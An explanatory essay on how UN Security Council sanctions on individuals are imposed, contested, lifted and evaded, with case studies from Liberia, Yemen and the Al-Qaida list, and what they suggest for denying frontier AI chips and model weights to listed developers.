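# UN sanctions on individuals and what they suggest for denying access to frontier AI chips and model weights

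## What a sanctions listing does, and what an AI listing would withhold

When the UN Security Council imposes sanctions on individuals, every member state must freeze their assets and stop them from crossing its borders. The Council has listed presidents, rebel commanders and people who raise money for terrorist groups. Many of them have kept much of their wealth and influence because relatives hold property for them, companies trade on their behalf and friendly governments protect them. The United States now keeps a list of foreign companies that may not buy advanced AI chips without a licence. A list of this kind could also name individuals, as well as firms that rent out computing power, and could deny them trained AI models as well as chips. Whether it would work better than UN sanctions depends largely on what it withholds and how easily friends of those listed could supply it instead.

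### From embargoes on countries to lists of names

The Council's authority comes from Article 41 of the Charter of the United Nations, the organisation's founding treaty. Once the Council has determined that something threatens international peace, it may decide on measures short of armed force and call on member states to apply them. The article's examples are all measures against countries, such as cutting trade, postal and air links or breaking off diplomatic relations. But the list is open-ended, and the Council has long read it as covering measures against a single person. A decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States. Under Article 25, all member states have agreed to carry out such decisions, including the great majority that had no vote.

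The Council used this power sparingly at first. The earliest sanctions regime, meaning a set of measures that deals with one situation, dates from 1966 and concerned Southern Rhodesia, now Zimbabwe (UN News, *UN sanctions*). South Africa was the only other target of mandatory sanctions during the Cold War. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council banned almost all trade with Iraq and kept the embargo in place until 2003. The embargo harmed ordinary Iraqis, and *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker and Hudáková, 2015) gives that harm as the main reason for the turn to targeted sanctions, which restrict particular people, organisations, goods or regions and leave the rest of a country's trade alone.

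The embargo on Iraq also did little to weaken its rulers. An authoritarian government can pass the losses on to its opponents and reward its supporters, and *How and when do sanctions work?*, by Biersteker and van Bergeijk, cites Iraq in the 1990s as a case where this strengthened the government. Measures against named people seemed to solve both problems. They also suit bargaining better, because the Council can tighten or relax them gradually, whereas easing a total embargo tends to look like weakening resolve. The Council last imposed a new total embargo in 1994, on Haiti, and Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) describes every sanctions regime since 2004 as targeted. In 2011, for example, the Council voted unanimously for a travel ban and an asset freeze on Muammar Qadhafi's family and some of his officials, along with an arms embargo on Libya, as the United Nations reported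 at the time.

### What a freeze and a travel ban forbid

Resolution 2653 of October 2022, on Haiti's gangs and their backers, is a typical modern sanctions resolution. Tractatenblad's *Handvest van de Verenigde Naties* (2022), an issue of the Dutch government's treaty series, reprints the resolution's English text.

The asset freeze in that resolution imposes two duties on states. They must freeze "without delay" all funds, other financial assets and economic resources on their territory that a listed party owns or controls, directly or indirectly. They must also stop their own nationals, and anyone else on their territory, from making funds or resources available to that party. The freeze also covers entities the listed party owns or controls and anyone who acts on its behalf. It therefore applies to proxies, the relatives, associates and companies that stand in for a listed party, even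 when they are not listed themselves. But these proxies still have to be identified, so a bank with an account in a cousin's name has to work out whose money it is.

A freeze leaves the owner with title to the assets, and the account may earn interest as long as the interest is frozen too. A state may release money for food, rent, medicine, taxes or a lawyer's reasonable fees if it notifies the sanctions committee (all fifteen Council members, who manage the regime's list) and the committee does not object within five working days. Larger, unusual payments need the committee's approval.

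The travel ban is simpler. States must prevent listed individuals from entering or passing through their territory, but no state has to turn away its own citizens. The ban therefore confines someone with one passport to one country, which may be no great hardship for a person in power. It restricts someone with two passports less, and in the Haiti resolution the Council voiced concern that people with several nationalities could undermine the ban by traveling between their home states. The committee can also permit travel on humanitarian grounds, including religious obligation, and the ban does not apply to travel necessary for a court case. Neither measure requires anyone to arrest the listed person.

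Legally, all these duties fall on states, because the Council has no border guards or bank inspectors of its own. Each state writes the measures into domestic law, and border officers and, to a large extent, private firms then carry them out. Banks screen customers and payments. Airlines can help too. In 2010 the committee for Al-Qaida and the Taliban saw merit in states drawing airlines' attention to the list, according to a presentation on the website of ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. United Nations University's *UN Targeted Sanctions* (2017) reports that when banks cannot tell whether a payment would benefit a listed party, a growing number refuse all business with people in the country concerned, a practice known as de-risking. Uncertainty about who is behind a transaction therefore shuts out many people who are not listed, while still letting some listed people through.

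Screening is possible only if a list entry identifies one specific person. The UN Security Council's *UNSC consolidated list of sanctions* (2026) gives six spellings that count as good-quality matches, and one weaker alias, for a Qatari man whom the Council's committee listed in January 2015. It also gives his passport number and its expiry date, his national identification number and the district where he lives. The committee amended the entry three times between November 2020 and March 2021. The list is amended continually, and the UN Security Council (2026) announced another batch of changes on 4 September 2026. This upkeep is tedious, but each entry still refers to the same person even if he changes his passport, his address or the spelling of his name.

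### Coerce, constrain, signal

Whether a listing works depends on what the Council wanted it to achieve. Researchers who study UN sanctions distinguish three purposes, and most sanctions regimes have all three to some degree.

Biersteker and his colleagues judge that nearly 60% of the Council's sanctions resolutions are primarily meant to coerce, that is, to make the target change its behaviour. Biersteker and Hudáková credit sanctions with helping to ensure that Côte d'Ivoire held the 2010 election its leaders had promised in earlier agreements. The limits of coercion showed within weeks, when President Laurent Gbagbo lost the vote and refused to accept the result.

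To constrain a target is to limit what it can do, whatever it wants. The Council has made no specific demands on the leaders of Al-Qaida since the attacks of September 2001, presumably because nobody expected them to comply. Instead, it set out to cut the group off from money and arms. Biersteker and Hudáková report that after 2001 Al-Qaida almost entirely lost the ability to move funds across borders through ordinary banks. Constraint can also succeed partially, by raising the target's costs, delaying it or forcing it to change its methods.

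Signalling means stating a norm and marking someone as having broken it. When the Council's resolutions named Jonas Savimbi, the leader of Angola's UNITA rebels, as the man preventing a ceasefire, support for him became harder to justify. The people listed seldom feel ashamed. Biersteker and van Bergeijk mention individuals who thought their financing of terrorism was just and were unmoved by their listing, but whose neighbours shunned them.

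One measure can do several of these jobs. A freeze that pushes a donor to stop paying for attacks (coercion) also leaves the attackers with less to spend (constraint). An AI listing would probably constrain more than it coerced. A government that denies chips to a foreign developer hopes the developer will build less capable systems, or build them later, because it can hardly expect the developer to give up AI. The success of an AI list would therefore depend mostly on how much harder and slower it made the work.

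### What an AI developer needs

A modern AI model is a mathematical function with adjustable values called weights. The largest models have a trillion or more. To train a model, a developer runs vast amounts of text and other data through it, adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to improve the output. The processing capacity for this is called compute, and consists mostly of specialised chips in data centres.

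By rough arithmetic, training a frontier model, one of the most capable of its day, takes tens of thousands of chips. The largest training runs had passed 10^26 arithmetic operations by 2025. A leading AI chip of that period could perform about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, one chip would need 2.5 × 10^11 seconds, or about 8,000 years. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 32,000 chips running at once.

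Those chips also have to sit close together. After each batch they must combine their results before the next step can begin, and cables inside one building carry far more data than lines between cities. Some developers now split a run across several sites, but they need very fast links between them to do it. With cooling and networking, a cluster of 32,000 such chips draws something like 45 megawatts. All this makes training conspicuous in a way that money is not. A cousin can hold a bank account for a listed man, but not many cousins can take delivery of 32,000 chips and find a power station to feed them. (A company with no listing of its own can, and it can then rent the chips out over a network to a user in another country.)

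This expensive training produces a file of weights. A trillion weights at one byte each take up a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with a copy can run the model without repeating the training, and on far less hardware. A single server with eight high-end chips can hold a model of that size in memory. Serving millions of customers takes many more chips, but a laboratory or an army unit with a modest number of users does not need them. Copying the file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. Suppliers can keep withholding compute because a developer always needs more of it, but the holder of the weights can withhold them only until the first copy gets out.

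The Haiti resolution also contains a less familiar measure, a targeted arms embargo, which is closer to this kind of denial than the asset freeze is. States must prevent listed parties from being supplied with weapons, spare parts, and training and technical assistance connected with military activities. The freeze immobilises what the target already has, while the embargo stops others from supplying more. An AI listing would mostly work like the embargo and leave a developer's existing chips running. The loss to the target therefore depends on how much it was buying from outside. Biersteker and van Bergeijk likewise find that sanctions in general are weak where there was little trade to interrupt.

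### Denial by name, by place and by the thing supplied

A supplier can apply three tests before it hands anything over. It can check who the customer is and refuse anyone on a list. It can check where the goods are going and refuse everyone in certain territories. Or it can check what the product is and withhold anything above a certain capability, or of a certain kind, unless the authorities approve the sale.

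The Council has used all of these, usually in combination. It lists people by name, as in Haiti. It has banned arms sales to every party in a territory, as in Somalia from 1992, and restricted particular goods, such as rough diamonds from Sierra Leone and technology that North Korea could use for weapons of mass destruction. Of the 63 phases of UN targeted sanctions that Biersteker and his colleagues studied, 73% included measures on individuals and 92% included restrictions on some sector, most often arms.

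American controls on AI chips also combine them. Whether a seller needs a licence depends partly on the chip's performance and destination, and the Entity List, a US Commerce Department list of foreign parties, adds restrictions on particular companies.

Each test can be evaded. A listed customer can buy through someone who is not on the list. A ban on a territory fails if a buyer in a neighbouring country resells the goods into it, or if the customer uses chips located elsewhere. A limit on the product gives manufacturers a reason to design something just below it. Listing by name is the most precise of the three tests but the most demanding to enforce, because enforcers must know who the customer really is. Tests by place and by product do not depend on that knowledge, but they also restrict customers who have done nothing wrong.

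Every UN member state must enforce a UN listing. Restrictions on AI today, by contrast, come from individual governments, or from companies that decide, within the law, which countries and customers may use their models. An American listing binds people under American jurisdiction and can apply to American goods abroad, but no other government has to enforce it.

The UN has no sanctions list for AI developers. The fourteen regimes that Security Council Report counted at the end of 2023 dealt with armed conflicts and their aftermath, terrorism, North Korea's weapons programmes, gang violence in Haiti, a coup in Guinea-Bissau and a political assassination in Lebanon. OpenSanctions, a database of sanctions lists, recorded the same kinds of programmes in April 2025, and the UN measures on Iran that came back into force later that year concern nuclear and missile work. Article 41 does not rule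 out a list of AI companies, provided the Council first finds a threat to the peace. But most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and either country could veto the resolution.

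## How names go onto the UN list and come off it

A veto in the Security Council can prevent a whole sanctions regime, but blocking a single name within an existing regime is easier, because sanctions committees decide by consensus and any of the fifteen members can refuse. Niederberger and Biersteker (2022) point out in *UN Individual Sanctions Listing and Delisting Patterns* that this makes the committees stricter than the Council itself. An elected member such as Latvia, which has no veto over resolutions, can keep a name off a list. In most regimes it can also keep a name on, because removal needs consensus too.

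### From a proposal to a frozen account

A listing usually starts when a government sends the committee a name, identifying details, and a statement of case, which explains why the person meets the regime's criteria. Sometimes the name is first suggested by a panel of experts, independent investigators who report to the committee on violations. In many regimes the committee waits for the panel's first report before it names anyone. The Council can also skip the committee and name people in a resolution, as it did over the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea.

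The criteria allow a committee to list someone but never require it to, so choosing whom to name among those who might qualify is a political decision. In regimes that deal with civil wars, the criteria have grown in number and include killing civilians, recruiting children and sexual violence. Niederberger and Biersteker found that some regimes had more criteria than listed people. Committees can also interpret the criteria broadly. In 2018 the Libya committee listed five migrant smugglers although no criterion mentioned smuggling.

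Once the committee has the proposal, the name goes on the list unless a member objects by the deadline. A member that is not ready to agree can place a hold, which is formally a request for more time or information. It can keep the hold for months and then turn it into an objection. The committee works in private, and members need not give their reasons in public.

After approving a listing, the UN issues a press release and publishes a summary of the reasons. States then carry out the sanctions, and most copy the names into their own lists. In Canada, the UN lists take legal effect automatically, while the United States spreads the names across several of its own sanctions programmes. The Bahamas customs service also reposts committee notices on its website, including *Security Council ISIL (Da’esh) and Al-Qaida Sanctions Committee Removes One Entry*.

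Two international bodies add pressure that the Council lacks. *How UN Counter-Terrorism Sanctions Are Made* (Moiseienko 2023), a review of a book by the lawyer Gavin Sullivan, explains that banks look for listed customers largely because of rules against money laundering. Those rules follow recommendations from the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body whose standards are technically voluntary but widely observed. The Al-Qaida committee enlisted ICAO to help with travel bans. ICAO's security standards now cover the ability to process data on listed travellers, and a country that ignores those standards risks its airports' place in international aviation.

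Some governments go further than the Council asks. The UN imposed only a travel ban on the people it listed over the coup in Guinea-Bissau, but the EU also froze their assets. According to *Enhancing the Legitimacy of UN Security Council Sanctions* (Biersteker and van den Herik, 2026), being on the list kept people from running for office in Guinea-Bissau.

### When a member objects

At first, the need for consensus did little to hinder listings. Between 2001 and 2008 the Council added hundreds of people and organisations to its Al-Qaida and Taliban list. Wachtel writes in *Assessing the Utility of the UN’s Terrorism Sanctions Regime* that members deferred to whichever country proposed a name, usually the United States or Russia, with little regard for how much evidence that country's own law required.

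Masood Azhar had a more determined protector in China, a close ally of Pakistan. According to the committee's reasons for listing him, in the United Nations' *Mohammed Masood Azhar Alvi*, he founded the Pakistani armed group Jaish-i-Mohammed after India freed him from prison in 1999 in exchange for 155 hostages on a hijacked airliner. He has helped to finance the group since. The UN listed the group in October 2001 but did not list Azhar. India asked the committee to add him in 2009, 2016 and 2017, according to Chronicle India's *Masood Azhar Sanctioned by UNSC Sanctions Committee*. China placed holds on the later requests and then blocked them.

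On 14 February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police at Pulwama in Kashmir, and Jaish-i-Mohammed claimed responsibility. On 27 February the United States, Britain and France proposed listing the group's leader, Masood Azhar. China placed another hold in March. The United States then circulated a draft resolution to list him directly. This threatened to move the dispute out of a private committee and make China cast its veto in public. China lifted its objections on 1 May, according to Saudi Gazette's *UN adds Pakistani militant chief Masood Azhar to terror list* (2019), and the committee listed him the same day. The published reasons left out the Pulwama attack, although the request had relied on it. The omission presumably made the listing easier for China and Pakistan to accept.

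Azhar thus stayed off the list for more than seventeen years after his group was added. Political protection delayed his listing and gave him plenty of warning, and a person who expects an asset freeze can move his money first.

Western members use holds too. In June 2026, media outlets reported that France, Britain and the United States had placed a hold on a request from China and Pakistan to list the Balochistan Liberation Army, a separatist group that had claimed a large attack in Pakistan in January. According to Security Council Report's *Counter-Terrorism* (2026), the three countries said there was too little evidence linking the group to Al-Qaida or ISIL, the Islamic State group. They are unlikely to have acted out of sympathy for the separatists, since the United States had designated them as terrorists under its own law in 2025. Still, outsiders can hardly tell whether members place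 a hold because of the listing criteria or to help a friendly country or annoy a rival.

There are so many ways to block a new name that the list has fallen out of date. France complained in February 2026 that the committee for ISIL and Al-Qaida had agreed on only one new name in three years. Denmark, which had chaired the committee in 2025, warned that the list could lose its effect if it left out current terrorist leaders. In March, the committee added two Iraqis for their alleged part in ISIL's finances.

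### Kadi and the missing evidence

The early habit of deference harmed the people on the list. In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on suspicion of financing terrorism, and the EU froze his assets under a regulation that copied the UN's list. Nobody showed him the evidence or heard his side, and he had no one to appeal to. A senior UN official later told Biersteker and van den Herik that in those years "no one thought about individual rights to due process". From 2002 a listed person could ask his own government to take the matter up with the government that had proposed him, but this was little use if his own government was unwilling.

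Kadi could not sue the Security Council, so he challenged the EU measures that carried out its decision. He lost in 2005. The judges relied on the duty to carry out Council decisions and on Article 103 of the UN Charter, which puts Charter obligations above those in other treaties.

In 2008 the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, reversed that ruling. It held that an EU regulation must respect fundamental rights even when it only carries out a UN decision, and that EU judges must be able to review it in full. It did not rule on the UN listing itself. The EU had not told Kadi what the evidence against him was, so he could not answer it and a court could not check it. The freeze therefore also violated his right to property. The court left the freeze in place for three months to give the EU time to correct the fault.

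The EU sent Kadi a short summary of the UN committee's reasons, considered his comments and listed him again the same year. He sued again. The final judgment, in July 2013, required proof as well as disclosure. The authority that lists someone must give reasons, hear the reply and carefully examine whether the reasons are well founded. If the person disputes them, the authority must produce evidence that solidly supports at least one reason sufficient to justify the listing. It may withhold intelligence where security requires, but the judges can then uphold the listing only on the material they have. In Kadi's case, the court found every allegation either too vague to answer or unsupported by evidence.

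By then his assets had been frozen for more than ten years, and the UN had removed him from its list in 2012. The larger effect was on the Council. Governments worried that European states might stop enforcing listings if their highest court ordered them to, and that other countries would then treat listings as optional. Biersteker and van den Herik call this a legitimacy crisis. The Council could not ignore a threat to enforcement in Europe, because it depends on national authorities to freeze assets.

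### Two ways to ask for removal

The first remedy was weak. In December 2006, while Kadi's first case was under way, the Council set up the Focal Point for De-listing, an office in the UN Secretariat that receives petitions directly from listed people. It forwarded each petition to the governments concerned and, if none responded, to the whole committee. A petition failed unless a government recommended removal and every member of the committee then agreed. Niederberger and Biersteker see no jump in removals after 2006.

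In December 2009 the Council created an Ombudsperson for the Al-Qaida list, who gathers information from governments, interviews the petitioner and writes a report with a recommendation. Under a rule the Council adopted in 2011, the committee can reject a recommendation to remove a name only if all fifteen members agree. It has never done so. On any other UN list, a single member's objection is enough to keep a name on.

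By 28 March 2025 the office had taken 105 petitions to a decision, according to the UN Office of the Ombudsperson's *Rapport du Bureau du Médiateur* (2025). Petitioners won 72 of them, or 69%, which took 67 people and 28 organisations off the list. This rate suggests that the committee had not tested its evidence carefully. It doesn't show that two-thirds of all listings were mistakes, because people with strong cases are more likely to apply, and some of those who won may have deserved their listing at first and changed since.

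The procedure suits people better than organisations. Of the 112 petitions the office had accepted, individuals filed 104 on their own behalf. Biersteker and van den Herik note unanswered questions about who may represent a listed organisation and how representatives prove their authority. A list of AI developers would consist mostly of companies, whose owners and managers can change while a petition is pending.

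The office also has little practical independence. In one case the Ombudsperson, Richard Malanjum, could not interview a petitioner on time because the UN had no money for the trip, and the committee had to grant an extension. Malanjum resigned in March 2025, effective that October.

Everyone on the other UN lists still depends on the Focal Point. In 2025 that was 536 of 879 listed people and organisations, or 61%. Some have gone to court instead. Biersteker and van den Herik counted 50 legal challenges to UN listings concluded worldwide by 2023. Up to 2010, 18 of the 19 cases concerned the counter-terrorism list, but all 13 since 2017 have concerned other lists. Some courts now decline to hear a case until the petitioner has been to the Ombudsperson, which suggests they accept the office as a reasonable substitute for a judge.

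Aisha Qadhafi, the daughter of Libya's former ruler, used both routes. In 2021, an EU court annulled the European measures that carried out her travel ban, and the EU lost its appeal. She then petitioned through the Focal Point with the new Libyan government's support, and in October 2023 the UN committee lifted her travel ban but kept her assets frozen.

The Council strengthened the Focal Point in July 2024 by unanimously adopting resolution 2744. The Focal Point is to spend up to four months collecting information and then two months passing questions and answers between the petitioner and governments. It will write a full report for the committee but may not recommend an outcome. Security Council Report's *Sanctions* (2024) explains that the committee decides on the petition only if one of its members or another relevant state asks for it to proceed. That state no longer has to endorse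 the removal, a change Switzerland won late in the negotiations. The committee then decides by consensus, as usual.

Switzerland had wanted the committee to decide on every petition as a matter of course, and said so at the vote, as United Nations' *Security Council Bolsters Mandate of Focal Point for Delisting* (2024) records. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to appoint the new Focal Point within three months. When Biersteker and van den Herik finished their article, which came out in March 2026, he had still not done so, largely because the permanent members disagreed. (Removal from the American Entity List needs no such agreement among governments, since US agencies decide it themselves.)

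### Who comes off, and why

The UN does not keep removed names on its list, so Niederberger and Biersteker used UN press releases and several governments' sanctions lists to reconstruct who had come off. Their figures go up to 9 December 2021.

| UN regime | Ever listed | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIL and Al-Qaida | 601 | 251 | 42% |
| Iraq | 294 | 200 | 68% |
| Taliban | 186 | 46 | 25% |
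| North Korea | 164 | 9 | 5% |
| Iran | 121 | 37 | 31% |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 46 | 1 | 2% |
| Libya | 34 | 3 | 9% |
| Somalia | 21 | 2 | 10% |
| Central African Republic | 16 | 2 | 13% |
| Guinea-Bissau | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| Yemen | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Mali | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| South Sudan | 8 | 0 | 0% |
| Sudan | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The rows add up to 553 removals out of 1,523 listings. (Niederberger and Biersteker's totals, 516 and 1,486, seem to leave out the 37 Iranian removals.) More than a third of all names had therefore come off, but three regimes account for 90% of the removals, and each had a special reason. The Council was winding down its old measures against Iraq, trying to draw the Taliban into peace talks (mostly between 2009 and 2011), and cleaning up the Al-Qaida list under pressure from the courts. The Ombudsperson was responsible for less than half of that clean-up. Even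 by 2025, the office's cases had removed only 95 names, while 251 had left the list by 2021.

In the nine regimes for Yemen and the African countries, the committees had removed 10 of 157 names. Across all regimes, the people who were removed had waited an average of 132 months, or eleven years.

Offering to remove someone from the list can still help in negotiations. Gulbuddin Hekmatyar, an Afghan militia leader and former prime minister, had been on the list since the early 2000s for his ties to the Taliban. In September 2016 he signed a peace agreement with the Afghan government, which had offered to press for his removal in return. The UN lifted the sanctions in February 2017. But the wider effort to win over the Taliban by removing names from the list failed.

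Removal from the UN list may also change little in practice. At least 103 of the names the UN had removed by 2021 were still under American sanctions, 94 of them from the ISIL and Al-Qaida list. Governments generally read a UN removal as the end of their duty to impose sanctions, but some keep their own in place. If American sanctions remain, a bank that does business in dollars will keep refusing the customer. Even without national sanctions, a bank may count a past listing against someone.

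New listings have become rare since 2019. From 2019 to 2021, for the first time, the UN removed more names than it added each year. Niederberger and Biersteker attribute the drop in new listings at least partly to growing tension in the Council.

Ahmed al-Sharaa came off the list after he took power in Syria. He had led the Al-Nusrah Front, Al-Qaida's branch in Syria, and the UN listed him in 2013. He later broke with Al-Qaida and built a new coalition, Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham, which the UN treated as the same organisation under another name. In December 2024 his forces overthrew Bashar al-Assad, and he became interim president. The Council removed al-Sharaa from the list in November 2025, by a resolution on which China abstained. The committee removed Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham about three months later, in February 2026.

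Al-Sharaa came off the list because his position had changed, though nobody had shown that the 2013 listing was a mistake. Unlike Hekmatyar, who had to make peace with a government before he was delisted, al-Sharaa was by then leading one. Other governments wanted to deal with Syria, and an asset freeze and travel ban on its president stood in their way. By July 2026 the UN Secretary-General was reporting ISIL plots to kill him.

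### Monitoring and the dispute over Iran

Most UN sanctions stay in force until the Council votes to end them, so a single permanent member can preserve them with a veto. The panels of experts that investigate how people evade sanctions typically have mandates of about a year, which lapse without a new vote. A permanent member can therefore end the official investigation by vetoing a panel's renewal, while the sanctions themselves stay in force.

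Russia vetoed the renewal of the North Korea panel's mandate in March 2024. The panel, whose last report ran to some 600 pages, had documented Russia's own breaches of the sanctions (Kenyon, 2026, *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*). The listings and embargoes remained binding, but the committee lost its independent investigators. Later that year eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up their own monitoring team. It publishes findings but has no mandate from the Council, and Russia can dismiss it as a group of North Korea's opponents.

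Council members disagree about whether the UN sanctions on Iran are in force at all. When the Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal in resolution 2231, it set up a procedure known as snapback. If a party to the deal complained of serious violations, the old UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so none could use its veto to stop the sanctions returning. France, Britain and Germany started the procedure in August 2025. They and the United States say all the old sanctions came back in late September, including a list that once held 121 people and organisations.

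Russia and China reject this. They say the three countries' own conduct under the deal left them with no right to start the procedure. Russia also argues that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Iranian nuclear question is no longer before the Council, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reported. Under snapback, no member could veto the return of the sanctions, but the committee and the panel still needed cooperation from the members that had failed to stop it.

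That cooperation did not come, and by August 2026 the Council still had not agreed on who would chair its committees in 2026, a decision it normally makes by the previous October. Massoud (2026), in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock*, traced the delay mainly to a dispute over who should lead the Iran committee. Other disputes contributed. According to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), the United States had opposed Colombia's bid to chair the Haiti committee, apparently because of bad relations between the two presidents. The ten elected members and the five countries about to join them called the situation "institutionally, politically and operationally untenable" in a statement on the Latvian Foreign Ministry's *Joint press stakeout on subsidiary bodies*. Some work continued, and Denmark planned to chair an August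 meeting of the ISIL and Al-Qaida committee simply because it held the Council's presidency that month.

In September 2026 Russia and China opposed an attempt to reactivate the Iran committee (Massoud 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later, on 17 September, they vetoed an American draft that would have extended the mandate of the Iran panel. Eleven members voted for the draft and two abstained. Russia and China again argued that the nuclear deal had removed all UN measures on Iran (Nichols 2026, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*).

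Governments disagree about whether the restored Iranian listings are binding. A bank in Paris must freeze a listed Iranian's account, but Russia and China consider the UN listing void, and no court can force the two sides to accept one reading. By 1 October the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, according to *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026). Such a body could collect evidence of violations but could not make Russia or China recognise them as violations.

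## How listed people keep their money, movement and influence

A UN listing can have little effect on the listed person even when every government accepts it as binding. Some people have friends in power who decline to enforce it, and some have relatives or companies that hold property for them. These two methods work differently, though writers on sanctions often call both evasion. Political protection can operate openly because the protector does not mind who knows about it, whereas a proxy is useful only while banks and investigators cannot tell whom he works for. U4's *The circumvention of sanctions*, a review by an anti-corruption research centre, covers the hiding of assets and deliberately excludes political support. The UN's panels of experts have documented both methods, most fully in Liberia and Yemen, where they followed the same families and companies for years.

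### When the home government does nothing

Charles Taylor was president of Liberia from 1997 to 2003 and backed the rebels in neighbouring Sierra Leone's civil war. In 2001 the Council imposed a travel ban on senior Liberian officials. In 2004, after Taylor had gone into exile in Nigeria, it froze his assets and those of his associates.

Three years later, nobody had frozen any assets in Liberia itself, according to the UN Panel of Experts on Liberia (*Report of the Panel of Experts*, 2007). The transitional government, which included Taylor's supporters, had done nothing. The Council lifted its timber and diamond embargoes after reforms by Ellen Johnson-Sirleaf's elected government, but her officials said that Liberian law gave them no power to freeze assets. The justice minister sent an asset-freeze bill to the president's office in December 2006. It never reached the president, so in April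 2007 the minister asked a colleague to deliver it in person. The bill would then have had to pass a legislature that included two people on the freeze list, Taylor's former wife, Jewel Howard Taylor, and Edwin Snowe, a former head of the state oil company. Both still drew government salaries.

A home government can protect people in this way by doing nothing, perhaps unintentionally. A panel can easily detect this by asking what the government has frozen. Foreign governments did somewhat better. Lebanon had frozen $2.54 million belonging to one listed man, as well as a bank account of Snowe's that was $141,768 overdrawn. The United States had frozen $695,000 of real estate belonging to Benoni Urey, a close ally of Taylor.

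### Passports and borders

To break a travel ban, a listed person needs a travel document and a country that will let him in. While Taylor was president, his own government issued the documents. Africa Confidential's *Old habits die hard* (2001) reported that UN investigators had found that some of his officials broke the ban in the year it began. After his fall, another panel named 11 alleged violators, some of them repeat offenders, according to UN News' *Liberia’s sanctions are holding, UN report says*. The government may also have kept issuing passports to listed people, which does not itself breach the ban. UN News' *Liberia* (2009) says the panel was investigating reports that the government had issued them at least four passports, including a diplomatic one.

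Officials in some states in the region told the UN Panel of Experts on Liberia (2008) that they were unaware of the travel ban list and could do little along porous borders anyway. Many border officers would therefore not have known whom to refuse, and a listed traveller did not need a protector or a disguise. As a practical remedy, Liberia's main airport had just acquired passport readers and a new computer system.

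Better-equipped countries also let listed people in. Fares Mana'a, a Yemeni arms trafficker whom the UN listed in 2010 under its Somalia sanctions, visited Brazil, the Czech Republic, Egypt and France in January 2015 on a diplomatic passport. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2018), in a report first issued in January 2017, said it learned of the trip while investigating a possible breach of the arms embargo. It is unclear whether anyone in those four countries recognised him. By the end of 2016 he was a minister in the rebel administration in Yemen's capital, Sana'a.

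### Shares for a son

Ali Abdullah Saleh ruled Yemen for 33 years, until a popular uprising ended his presidency. He later allied himself with the Houthis, the rebel movement that took Sana'a in 2014, and the UN listed him on 7 November of that year. A few months later, the Yemen panel estimated his fortune at between $32 billion and $60 billion. DW's *Ex-Yemen President Saleh amassed 'up to $60 billion'* (2015) reported that most of it was in about 20 countries under false names, and that five Yemeni businessmen had helped him hide it. He also had plenty of warning, since the possibility of sanctions had come up nearly a year before the panel's report, according to The New Arab's *Deposed Yemen president Saleh 'may have $60bn fortune'*.

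The panel traced only a small part of that fortune, and the estimate may be far too high, but the part it traced shows how a transfer to a relative works. The family kept money in three companies, Albula, Weisen and Foxford Management, which were registered in the Turks and Caicos Islands, the British Virgin Islands and the Bahamas but shared a postal address in Geneva. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2016) cites company records showing that on 23 October 2014, 15 days before the listing, all the family's shares in Albula and Weisen passed to Saleh's son Khaled. Within a week, $33,471,993 and €734,786 moved from the three companies to Khaled's accounts in South-East Asia. In December he sent the money on to the United Arab Emirates and closed those accounts. Two banks froze the remaining money in the companies' accounts, about $4 million.

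The date of the share transfer mattered because an owner who had acquired the companies before the listing would look more legitimate. The UN Panel of Experts on Yemen came to suspect that someone had backdated it. Registers in two different countries showed the change on exactly the same day, but the certificates that named Khaled as owner bore different dates, all of them after the listing. Khaled had also run $83,953,782 through a dormant personal account in the Emirates within three weeks of 8 December 2014. (This sum may include the earlier $33 million.)

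A bank does not have to freeze a man's account just because his father is on a sanctions list. The investigators had to show that Khaled was acting for his father or for his brother Ahmed, whom the UN had also listed. One piece of evidence was that Khaled, the sole director of the company Trice Bloom, had made Ahmed an authorised signatory on its accounts. Khaled was not listed himself, so he could also travel. According to a credit card statement, he was in Munich, Budapest, Prague, Vienna and Zurich in late 2016 and early 2017.

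By January 2018 the UN Panel of Experts on Yemen (2018) had identified about $226 million in family assets, of which governments had frozen $35 million, or 16%. The total is rough because it counts some money twice, once when it left American banks and again when it arrived in the Emirates. Even so, it is less than 1% of the lowest estimate of Saleh's fortune. Saleh had died the previous month, which put the inheritance outside the panel's reach unless it benefited Ahmed or someone else on the list. Khaled could now hold some of the money as an heir.

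Relatives may hold a person's property long before that person is listed. The U4 review cites Moiseienko and colleagues, who think many corrupt officials already use proxies to hide where their money came from. A listing gives these officials another reason to keep doing so.

### Companies with borrowed names

The person named in a company's papers may know almost nothing about the company. In 1999, under Taylor, PLC Investments received Liberia's only mobile phone licence of its kind without competing for it. The licence gave PLC a 40% share in a new operator, Lonestar. Many people considered PLC a front for Taylor, but the UN Panel of Experts on Liberia could not establish who owned it because the company refused to produce the documents. Between 2004 and 2006, while the asset freeze was in force, Lonestar paid PLC more than $8 million in dividends and management fees.

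Two of Taylor's closest associates, Urey and Emmanuel Shaw, had represented PLC on Lonestar's board. Both were on the freeze list. After a panel publicised their role in June 2005, they replaced themselves with two little-known men. When investigators met one of them, S. Layola Flemming, he did not know he was chairman of the board. He remembered attending one meeting, about two years earlier, and said he received no pay. Lonestar's general manager confirmed that the company was paying its chairman $6,000 a month.

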